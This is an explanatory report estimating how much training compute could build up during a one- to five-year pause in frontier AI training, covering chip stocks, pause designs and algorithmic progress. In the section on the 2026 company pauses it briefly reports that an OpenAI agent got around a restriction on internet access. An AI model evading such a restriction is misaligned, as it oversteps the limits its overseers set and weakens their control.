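# Estimating how much effective compute accumulates during a multi-year pause in frontier AI training

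## What the estimate measures and why it is made

AI developers first train a large model, then run it. In training, computers process a vast amount of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its predictions improve. One complete training process is called a training run. Researchers measure the size of a run by its "compute", the amount of arithmetic it involves, because runs with more compute have tended to produce more capable models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

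In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models of the day) signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" AI development. One way to do that is a training pause, a rule that stops or caps frontier training runs for a period. Such a rule may not restrict chip production or data-center construction, in which case computing hardware would keep accumulating during the pause. The estimate gives the size of the largest training run that someone could carry out on the day a pause of one, three or five years ends, and the number of actors who could do it.

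### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 2×10^15 FLOP per second in a compact 8-bit number format. A person doing one sum a second would need about 60 million years to do as many. According to an overview by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, the largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, so larger runs may well exist.

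Because chips differ in speed, a plain count of them is a poor measure of compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI considers peak 8-bit speed the most useful single measure of a chip, but an imperfect one, because no chip reaches its peak speed in practice.

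Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. A single chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* estimates that inference as a whole makes up roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. Most AI chips can do both inference and training, which matters for a pause because a chip that spends three years answering customers' questions can start training the week the pause ends.

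The growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity depends on the workload. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026 reports that capacity for agentic inference (long tasks that a model works through step by step) rose 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold. A Russian trade-press account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. It attributes the 4.6-fold rise mainly to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which have the memory and connections that agentic inference needs. It also reports a test in which one of those chips reached only about half the throughput that Epoch AI's model predicted. The 2.6 figure is the better starting point for estimating training runs, because the 4.6 figure describes a particular inference workload. Treating 4.6 as the growth in training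 capacity would overstate the size of a run after one year by about three-quarters.

The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and working on a given date, and additions are the capacity of the new chips delivered in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes a quarter to get from sale to service. Google's TPUs alone added 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

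The stock of AI chips and the yearly additions to it grow at different rates, and people confuse them. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that additions have doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, applies the same nine months to the total number of chips, and so projects growth from 20 million now to about 200 million by the end of 2028. The error matters little as long as additions keep growing at a steady rate, because the stock then comes to grow at that rate too. Suppose the stock is 20 million H100e, of which 12 million arrived in the past year. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the next three years bring 30, 75 and 187.5 million, and the stock reaches 312.5 million, 15.6 times its starting size.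 If additions stay flat at 12 million a year, the stock still grows to 56 million, 2.8 times its starting size. A pause that stopped chip orders from growing would move the world from something like the first case toward the second.

The last unit is effective compute, which is the physical number of FLOP multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of fewer operations. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that summarizes other people's research, reports that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a gain of 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Compounded over several years, that spread becomes one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation.

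### Why the chips that pile up are a worry

The worry is that if chips keep accumulating during a pause, a developer could jump within months of its end from the largest pre-pause models to far bigger ones, with no intermediate models from which to learn what goes wrong. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) frames this as a choice between two years of progress spread over two years and two years of no progress followed by the same amount all at once. On this view, time is most valuable late in AI development, when researchers have the most capable models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones would look like.

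In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applied the point to treaties. An international agreement would leave a great deal of compute unused for building better models, they wrote, and "this excess compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves" ("takeoff" means a rapid climb in AI capability). They see much less of a problem with a purely American pause because it would be shorter. They think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a pause by one country could last a year or so, while an agreement between the two could last years and potentially decades. Their earlier scenario, AI 2040, proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the surplus.

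AI Impacts holds that a cap on training leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and if developers can then make up the lost ground. A cap that rose a little every year would release the surplus slowly. AI Impacts calls the general claim that slowing AI must backfire in this way "far too strong". That seems right, but how strong the claim should be is hard to settle without an estimate of the surplus.

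### One word with several meanings

The surplus is usually called "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang", but writers use these terms in different ways. AI Impacts defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by scaling up training, and suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. A commenter on the AI Impacts post thought most people had inference (running models) in mind. The commenter guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and takes about 8 to run, so whoever trains such a model could immediately run more than a thousand copies of it on the same chips. In an older usage, the overhang is spare hardware that could be put to use once a missing algorithm is found. Other writers measure it as the gap between where AI stands after a pause and where it would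 have stood without one.

From here on, compute overhang means the amount by which the largest feasible training run at the end of a pause exceeds the largest run made before it. The largest feasible run is the biggest single run that one actor could carry out on a given date with the chips it can gather. The overhang ratio is the size of that run divided by the size of the earlier one. The physical ratio counts only FLOP, while the effective ratio also includes better algorithms. A ratio of 100 equals two orders of magnitude, the unit AI Impacts uses. The ratio measures inputs to training, not how capable the resulting model would be.

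### The formula

The size of any training run is a product of five things:

FLOP in the run = S × a × v × u × T

S is the compute stock in H100e. The share of that stock which one actor puts into the run is a. The peak speed of one H100 is v, or 2×10^15 FLOP a second. Utilization, u, is the fraction of peak speed that the run really achieves, and T is its length in seconds. Write this once for the last run before the pause (subscript 0) and once for the largest feasible run after it (subscript 1), and divide the second by the first. The speed v is the same in both and drops out:

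Physical overhang ratio = (S₁/S₀) × (a₁/a₀) × (u₁T₁ / u₀T₀)

Effective overhang ratio = physical overhang ratio × A

The effective overhang ratio is the growth of the stock, times the change in the share that one actor can gather, times the change in run length and utilization, times A, the gain from better algorithms between the two dates.

Because the estimate is a ratio, an error that applies equally at both dates cancels out. For example, if Epoch AI overestimates every chip's compute by 20%, the ratio doesn't change.

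The formula's terms also match what has driven growth in training compute so far. Heffernan reports Epoch AI's breakdown for frontier models since 2018, in which the number of chips per cluster grew 1.7 times a year, chip speed 1.4 times, and run length 1.5 times. Together, the first two factors increase a single cluster's capacity in H100e about 2.4 times a year. The formula represents that growth as stock times share and has a separate term for run length.

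The share needs the most care because the ratio compares a run that could happen after the pause with one that did happen before it. Before a pause, a developer doesn't put all its chips into one run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that final training runs take only a minority of developers' research spending on compute, and serving customers also takes many of the chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, the combined fleets of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably came to less than 4 million H100e when 2025 ended, under a quarter of the world's working stock. If a developer put a fifth of its fleet into its last run before the pause and all of it into the first one after, the ratio would rise fivefold without any new chips. That possibility belongs in the estimate, but the pause did not create it.

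A toy example shows the formula at work. The numbers are invented, apart from the starting run, which comes out near Grok 4's size.

| | Before the pause | After three years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stock | 10 million H100e | 80 million H100e | 8 |
| Share in one run | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Run length, at 30% utilization | 100 days | 125 days | 1.25 |
| **Physical size of the run** | 5.2×10^26 FLOP | 7.8×10^27 FLOP | **15** |
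| Gain from better algorithms | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| **Effective size of the run** | 5.2×10^26 FLOP | 6.2×10^28 FLOP | **120** |

The same pause gives an overhang of 15× or 120×, depending on whether the estimate includes algorithmic progress, so a reader learns very little from "the overhang would be 15×" alone.

Errors in the formula's four terms also multiply. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. If all four terms were that uncertain and their errors were independent, the result would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 either way. If the errors all pointed in the same direction, the factor would be 5. The result is therefore better given as a range, such as "tens" or "hundreds", than as 120.

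### Larger than what?

The overhang ratio compares the run after the pause with the last run before it, and so measures the size of the jump. It is often confused with a comparison between the run after the pause and the no-pause run, which is the run somebody would have trained by the same date without a pause. That comparison measures how far the pause has left developers behind where they would otherwise have been when it ends.

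Suppose that, in the toy example, the largest run would have grown fourfold a year without a pause. After three years it would have been 64 times the size of the last run before the pause. The first run after the pause is 15 times that size, which is a very big jump but less than a quarter of the no-pause run. The gap widens when algorithmic progress is included. If algorithms improve threefold a year without a pause and twofold a year during one, the no-pause run has 1,728 times the effective compute of the last run before the pause, while the run after the pause has 120 times, about a fourteenth as much. Both comparisons are correct, so someone could cite the 120-fold jump to argue that pauses are dangerous or the one-fourteenth ratio to argue that they work.

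The overhang can't make a larger training run possible than would have been feasible without the pause, because a pause adds no chips to the world. If the chip stock, the developer's share of it and the run length are the same, the largest feasible run on a given date is the same with or without the pause. It is smaller if the pause slows chip orders or research. The pause replaces a gradual increase in the size of training runs with a standstill followed by a jump.

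The size of the no-pause run is also a shaky projection. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, the largest run would grow 125-fold in three years. But the chip stock grew only 2.6-fold in the most recent year, so the share of chips used, the length of the run and utilization would together have to contribute almost another doubling every year. Those gains are limited, because a single run can't use more than all the chips and few developers will wait several years for one to finish. Growth in the largest run must eventually slow toward growth in the stock. The later that happens, the smaller a post-pause run will be relative to the no-pause run.

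The estimate starts with what the pause stops and what keeps growing. It then measures the chip stock and the largest training run on the day the pause begins, projects chip production, and checks whether anyone can house, power and pay for the new chips. Next, it estimates how large a single run the stock could support, accounts for the gain from algorithms, works through the one-, three- and five-year cases, and counts the actors who could carry out such a run.

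## Specify what the pause stops and what keeps growing

Four terms in the formula can grow while nobody trains a frontier model: the compute stock, the share of it that one actor can gather, the length and utilization of the training run, and the gain from better algorithms. Each proposed rule limits only some of them. The stock of chips that could train a new model might grow 15-fold in three years under a plain cap on training, but it would eventually shrink under a rule that replaces those chips with ones that can't train. An estimate therefore has to start with what the rule forbids.

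ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes rules that restrict a company's inputs, such as compute, from rules that make it hold back a finished model for safety tests. Rules that only delay releases create no overhang, because the developer goes on training larger models in the meantime.

### Rules that stop training and leave chip sales alone

The simplest training pause caps the number of FLOP a single run may use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives compute thresholds as an example of how authorities could restrict training. Under such a cap, chipmakers still sell chips, builders still put up data centers, and researchers still run experiments below the limit, so all four terms keep growing.

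Effective compute can still grow under a cap on FLOP. If the cap equals the size of the last run before the pause, a developer can train a new model at the cap every year, each time with better algorithms. In the previous section's toy example, algorithms improved eightfold over three years, and the largest feasible run was 120 times the effective size of the last run before the pause. But it was only 15 times the effective size of a model trained at the cap in the pause's final month, because that model already had the eightfold gain. Researchers would also have had several intermediate models to study. To hold capabilities constant, a government would have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

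The cap's level also determines whose last training run serves as the baseline. *AI breakout time*, a proposal modeled on the old Iran nuclear deal, describes two ways to freeze the frontier. A government could hold each company at its current level, or it could let laggards catch up with the leader but go no further. The leader's overhang ratio is the same either way, but if laggards may catch up, more companies will have trained a frontier model by the time the pause ends.

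The AI Futures Project's stopgap for the United States is stricter. Companies could use their compute only for inference for outside customers and would have to leave any excess idle, so they would have none for training or experiments. The AI Futures Project sees two main ways progress could continue. Developers train partly on data generated by other models, and a company that saw the rule coming could stockpile this data beforehand. Human engineers would also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, so algorithmic progress would slow but not stop. Some of these improvements would help training too, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the successful attempts, and producing those attempts is inference.

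The hardware overhang would hardly change if the chips' owners were willing to turn customers away when the pause ended. The AI Futures Project thinks that an international pause without preparation might require each country to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a while. These chips would still count toward the stock, since their owners could switch them on again, but few people would order more.

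For the longer term, the AI Futures Project prefers percentages, for example at least 70% of compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that companies publish. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities, and the group assumes that the safety research would improve them as much as another 5% would. The compute allowed for capabilities would grow with the fleet. If the fleet grew 15.6-fold in three years, as in the previous section's example with steadily rising additions, 5% of the new fleet would equal 78% of the old one, and 10% would equal more than one and a half times the old one. The AI Futures Project would adjust the percentages as measured capabilities rose. Without that adjustment, the rule would stop constraining capabilities work within a few years, and little overhang would build up because companies would no longer be pausing much.

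### Rules that act on the chips themselves

A freeze on compute growth directly limits the largest term in the estimate. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, argues for first banning new compute and new chip factories, then letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post for AI 2040, its scenario of an international slowdown, proposed a similar plan called "Plan A*" and guessed that it could gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

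In the toy example, the stock grew eightfold in three years. Holding it at 10 million H100e and changing nothing else would cut the effective ratio from 120 to 15, the product of a 1.5-fold larger share, a 1.25-fold longer run and an eightfold gain from algorithms. The real figure would probably be lower, since researchers would have fewer chips for testing new algorithms. Freezing the stock means that new chips only replace old ones, whereas freezing yearly output lets the stock keep growing. In the previous section's example with flat additions, the stock still reached 2.8 times its starting size in three years. A ban on new factories alone is weaker still, because existing factories can move to faster designs.

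Forethought's main argument for a freeze is that it is easier to reverse. If software progress turned out to be the more dangerous route, governments could allow more chips later, but if they had let the stock grow, they would have to persuade people to destroy data centers. Forethought concedes that software leaks more easily than hardware, which would help secret projects. It also thinks large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small models that reason in a form people can't read, and a freeze favors the small ones.

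The "hardwired pause" would go further by switching factories from training-capable chips to inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but can't practically train new ones. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived. More than two dozen researchers proposed the pause in a working paper in early October 2026, and three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarized it in Mint. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training needs, and that the pause might last about ten years.

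Under this design, S should count only training-capable chips, because most of the total compute stock would eventually be useless for training. The result depends heavily on how long the factories take to switch. Suppose 20 million H100e of training-capable chips exist on the first day and governments retire a fifth of what remains each year, a rate invented for the example. If the factories switch at once, 16 million H100e remain after one year, 10 million after three and 6.6 million after five. Suppose instead that the switch takes a year, that 30 million more H100e arrive in the meantime and that retirement starts only afterwards. The stock is then 50 million after one year, 32 million after three and back to about 20 million after five. Fithian acknowledges that producing the new chips would take time and that governments would need a plan for existing ones until then.

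Even 6.6 million H100e is a large stock of compute. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips, probably for four to six months. A phase-out on this schedule would leave enough hardware for many such runs five years in, so for most of the decade the pause would depend on a census of existing chips and inspections to check that nobody trains on them. Fithian thinks a census is feasible because businesses leave a paper trail when they buy and write off expensive equipment. Mint also suggests internationally governed research sites that would keep some training-capable chips, which would give whoever controlled the sites a head start when the pause ended.

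Training and inference may also not stay separate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary may become unreliable for regulators as developers get more capability out of inference and as methods for adapting finished models improve. It adds that inspectors can now tell the two apart by their patterns of computation, but that this may become harder as the patterns converge. An inference-only rule could also leave owners with a huge supply of approved models producing data for later training. For these reasons, the estimate can't treat inference-only chips as worth exactly zero.

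A chip with one model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) built into its circuits is the most secure version, because it can't run anything else. Such chips already exist. According to the Mint paper, frequent new models limit their appeal to buyers, but a pause would remove that obstacle. Their savings are limited, though. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out that fixing the weights removes the need to fetch them from memory but not the need to move the intermediate results that a model computes while it answers. If inference-only chips were only a little cheaper to run, data-center owners would have less reason to replace their old chips voluntarily.

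The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, has proposed an international agreement that caps training runs in FLOP and gathers AI chips into monitored facilities. The cap works as in the simple design, but MIRI's goal calls for a low cap. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, for instance, would be 1/500 of the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. Developers would then spend the pause training much smaller models than before, and their first run afterward would be a huge jump in scale from their most recent ones.

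Gathering most of the chips in a few facilities makes cheating easier to spot, but it could also raise a, the share of the stock that one actor can put into a single run. That share is small partly because many owners hold the chips in many places. If the agreement collapsed, a government with one of these facilities on its territory might be able to seize it and put far more of the world's stock into one run than any company could have before. This may not happen, but a pessimistic case should include it.

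In Plan A, the main proposal of the AI 2040 scenario, the United States and China agree to pause but keep the chips, under threat of destruction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centers that both can audit. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes a temporary halt to all new training, probably enforced by checking that chips only run existing models, after which training resumes and companies must publish their algorithms. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, adds that governments would auction permits to limit how fast new compute comes online.

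Forethought calculates that, even with permits, the compute stock in the scenario would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It quotes the scenario's supplement as assuming growth of about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, roughly twice as fast as the stock has grown recently, and 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (1.3-fold to twofold) a year from 2034 to 2040. AI 2040 pauses most software progress rather than training itself, so developers would be using much of this compute, and comparing it with the last training run before the deal overstates the jump.

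Forethought worries about how fast AI would advance if the pause broke down. It cites an AI Futures Project estimate that every tenfold increase in compute speeds up an "intelligence explosion", a loop in which AI systems improve their own software, about fivefold. With 100 times the compute, a loop that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. With 10,000 times, it would take less than a day. Companies would also have a store of published algorithms that regulators had banned them from using. A company that broke the deal could adopt them all at once, so A in the formula would jump on the day the deal ended.

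Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to prevent this. Nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. China's data centers would be in Canada and need permission from the United States. If one side cheated, the other would cut off permission and destroy the cheater's data centers. Forethought doubts that anyone would detect cheating within days, or strike before the cheater had copied its models elsewhere, but it doubts most that a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would lead each side to spare the other's data centers, but the plan needs each side to be willing to destroy them. The victim of the cheating would lose its own data centers too, and both sides would have to destroy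 chip factories and robots, and with them most of the physical economy, to stop the cheater from rebuilding quickly.

This design gives two estimates of the chip stock after a violation. If the threat works as planned, the stock falls to the chips that countries keep in reserve outside the scheme. If governments hesitate, the surplus survives. It is better to report both estimates, because their average would be a stock that occurs in neither case.

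### Would anyone keep buying chips?

Every pause design that leaves chip sales alone assumes that buyers would still want chips. Developers buy some chips to train new models, and a pause would remove that reason to buy, at least for a while. Heffernan estimates that inference takes about two-thirds of AI compute, so a crude starting point might be that a third of purchases depend on training and research.

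The table starts with the previous section's stock of 20 million H100e, 12 million of which arrived in the past year. It then shows how that stock would change over a three-year pause under different buyer reactions, which are invented for illustration.

| What buyers do | Additions in years 1, 2 and 3 (million H100e) | Stock after three years (million H100e) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
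| Carry on, with additions growing 2.5-fold a year | 30, 75, 187.5 | 312.5 | 15.6× |
| Drop the training third; the rest grows 2.5-fold a year | 20, 50, 125 | 215 | 10.8× |
| Drop the training third; the rest grows 1.5-fold a year | 12, 18, 27 | 77 | 3.9× |
| Drop the training third; the rest stays flat | 8, 8, 8 | 44 | 2.2× |

Losing every training purchase lowers the result by about 30%, and slower growth in inference demand cuts it by almost another two-thirds. The result therefore depends most on whether AI use would keep growing if the models stopped improving.

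Current demand for running models looks very strong. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that the price of tokens, the units AI services bill by, had fallen nearly 60% since May. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) also reports her saying that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were paying up to twice their original rate. Rents for a newer chip, the B300, had risen more than 60%. If old chips rent for more while their output sells for less, customers must be using them much more intensively or getting much more output from each one.

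That is good evidence that customers would use the chips during the first year of a pause, but weaker evidence about the third. Kress was selling chips, and rents reflect demand for training models as well as running them. Some of the growth in use surely comes from new models that can do things older ones couldn't, and a pause would stop that growth. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt American developers, even though their lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese rivals.

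Demand would have the most trouble keeping up with supply under the external-inference rule, because the rule would also push research chips into the inference market. If inference now uses two-thirds of all compute, moving the rest over would raise inference capacity by half almost immediately. The stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so this equals about five months of growth. If demand kept growing at its old pace, it would absorb the extra capacity in about that time. Otherwise, prices would fall, which would reduce chip orders.

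Buyers also depend on lenders, who may care more about future models than current customers do. Observer reports that some of Nvidia's customers need its financial backing to buy its equipment. According to Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria*, the Wall Street Journal found that investment firms had not yet paid out any of the roughly $500 billion in data-center loans they promised in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Sees Biggest Fall In 22 Months* reports that Nvidia's shares fell more than 14% in one day amid worries about slowing growth. None of this happened because of a pause, but it suggests that a multi-year pause could reduce financing well before it reduced the number of people using chatbots.

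Orders placed before the pause would keep chips coming for a while. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers at $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier, with $203 billion due in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. Nvidia would have to pay for much of that memory and factory capacity even if its customers no longer wanted the chips, so it would have good reason to cut prices and sell. Buyers' reactions to the pause therefore have a fairly small effect on the one-year estimate and a very large effect on the five-year estimate.

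How many chips developers buy during the pause also depends on its end date. If everyone knows that training will resume in three years, developers still have some reason to buy chips for training, because one that stops buying will resume behind its rivals. A pause with no end date, or one that bans training-capable chips outright, removes that reason to stockpile.

### What the company pauses of 2026 show

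OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily paused some training in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. In late September, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, it said it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no safety incident had caused it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay the same day, November 30.

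Chip sales kept growing. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, up 20% on the previous quarter and 103% on the year before. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year. Tom's Hardware calls it another record.

The quarter included both of OpenAI's pauses but ended before Anthropic's delay began, so its results can't reflect that delay. Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion, give or take 3%, for the following quarter, which has an extra week. Scaled to the usual thirteen weeks, that is about $121 billion, only 4% more than the quarter before. This is a marked slowdown, but it would be a mistake to blame it on a six-week delay at one company. Beth Kindig, an IO Fund analyst cited by Asianet Newsable, points out that Nvidia's growth also dipped during its last change of chip generation and then picked up again.

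Even if the companies involved had cut their chip purchases sharply, the effect on the number of chips added worldwide would have been hard to detect. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the world's working chips at the end of 2025. If all three had bought nothing for six weeks, and their share of purchases matched their share of the stock, the year's additions would have fallen by about 3%, while additions have been growing 2.5-fold a year. They also had little reason to buy less. A company that expects to start training in January doesn't cancel chips that arrive in March, and if it did, its rivals would gladly take them.

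Outsiders can't tell how much the Anthropic delay changed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical personal blog, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the real one. On October 26, the company's stock-market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and the company kept releasing models in the meantime. The blogger accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

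Unlike these, a binding pause of several years would also cover rivals, so nobody would be left to take the canceled orders. It would last longer than the wait for a chip order, and possibly longer than lenders would be willing to wait. Nvidia's record quarter is therefore no reason to prefer one row of the demand table over another, and the later cases need a range for the growth of additions.

### The designs side by side

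None of the pause designs limits how long a developer may train after the pause ends, so run length and utilization can rise under all of them. The table omits only these two terms. The entries that show the stock growing depend on buyers continuing to order.

| Design | Training-capable stock | Share one actor can gather | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on run size, chip sales untouched | Grows | Can rise, as developers move chips over from customers and experiments | Keep improving through smaller runs |
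| All compute on external inference | Grows | Can rise, since the whole fleet is free to switch on the last day | Improve more slowly, through human work on efficiency and data made in advance |
| Freeze on compute growth | Flat, or slow growth if the rule freezes only yearly output | Can rise, within a fixed stock | Keep improving, but with fewer chips for experiments |
| Hardwired pause | May rise until factories switch, then falls | Can rise, within a shrinking stock | Improve more slowly as training-capable chips disappear |
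| MIRI's agreement | Grows if the agreement permits new chips | Could rise sharply if a host government seized a facility | Improve through runs below a low cap |
| AI 2040 with mutual destruction | Grows about 100-fold by 2033; falls to the reserves if a government carries out the threat | Depends on which data centers survive | Held back, then a jump as banned methods come into use |

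## Measure the compute stock and the largest training run at the start

Calculating the overhang ratio requires the world's compute stock and the size of the largest training run to date, both as of the day a pause begins. Neither figure is public. Outsiders can estimate the stock to within about 25%, but the largest run in 2026 could be several times bigger or smaller than the best guess.

### From revenue to a number of chips

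Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they ship, but they do publish revenue, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates shipments from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits quarterly AI computing revenue between chip models using remarks on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price and multiplies the resulting number of chips by the model's speed relative to an H100.

For example, sales of the B300, Nvidia's best-selling chip in late 2025, came to roughly $23 billion in the third quarter of that year. At about $43,000 each, that is 540,000 chips. Each one counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the quarter's B300s add up to 1.37 million H100e. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

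Prices are the weakest input, because large buyers negotiate privately and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to those chips, which at $25,000 each would mean 5 million chips. That is too many to round down to 4 million, so Epoch AI uses a somewhat higher price, about $28,000 in 2024.

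Huang also said Nvidia had shipped 3 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. In H100e, the model's total is about 10.7 million and the total from Huang's figures is about 11.6 million, a gap of 7%. The match is good for a method that relies on press reports of prices. This is the most important check because Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the world total.

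The other chipmakers need other methods:

- **Google** buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, whose revenue from custom AI processors was about $13 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to Google. It estimates the price of a chip by adding up the cost of its parts and then adding Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make and about $12,000 to buy on this estimate, though one research firm puts the price at only $8,000.
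- **Amazon** disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI had previously inferred 2.5 million, mostly from the size of Amazon's data centers. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total.
- **Huawei** publishes no figures, so Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates. For 2025 these range from about 800,000 chips (the research firm SemiAnalysis) to 200,000 (the US Commerce Department). Epoch AI suspects that the low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China.

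The Amazon case suggests that Epoch AI's figures for the smaller chipmakers can be wrong by nearly a factor of two without changing the total much.

### The stock at the start of 2027

Epoch AI published the first edition of its AI chip sales database on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and the chips' own power draw at more than 10 gigawatts. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave about 20 million H100e for the end of 2025. Most of that increase of a third comes from one extra quarter of sales, because the January edition's Nvidia data stopped in late October 2025.

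More recent totals have to come from growth rates. Sales had reached about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, and capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year, so the total was about 31 million by mid-2026. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by chipmaker, puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of all sales, so chipmakers together sold about 4.5 million that quarter. If quarterly sales then grew at the recent pace of 2.5-fold a year, the first two quarters of 2026 added 5.7 and 7.1 million, which brings the mid-2026 total to about 33 million, close to the first estimate.

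The same pace gives about 9 million H100e for the third quarter of 2026, which fits what companies have reported since. Nvidia sold about 2.4 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025. Its data-center revenue was up 110% on the year in the quarter to late October 2026, and Epoch AI says AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so Nvidia probably sold about 6.5 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Google's TPUs accounted for another 2 million. Amazon, AMD and Huawei add 0.6 million, assuming they sold as much as in late 2025, which brings the total to about 9 million.

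Total sales had therefore reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. The worked cases start the pause on January 1, 2027. If chips take a quarter to go from sale to service, about 40 million H100e are in service that day.

### What the stock estimate misses

The delay between a chip's sale and its first use is the largest source of error. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks". The full delay can be longer because Nvidia may book a sale before the data center's owner receives the chip, for example when a server maker buys it first. With a delay of two quarters, about 31 million H100e would be working on January 1, 2027, compared with about 51 million with no delay. About 11 million H100e sold in the last three months of 2026 would go into service during the pause, even if nobody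 ordered another chip.

**Retired chips.** Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have switched off. This matters little today because the market has grown quickly and most AI chips are new. The January edition of the database counts only about 1.6 million H100e sold in 2022 and 2023, and if owners had scrapped all of them, the stock would be 4% smaller. After a five-year pause, however, the chips that make up most of today's stock would be old, so later cases need to include retirement.

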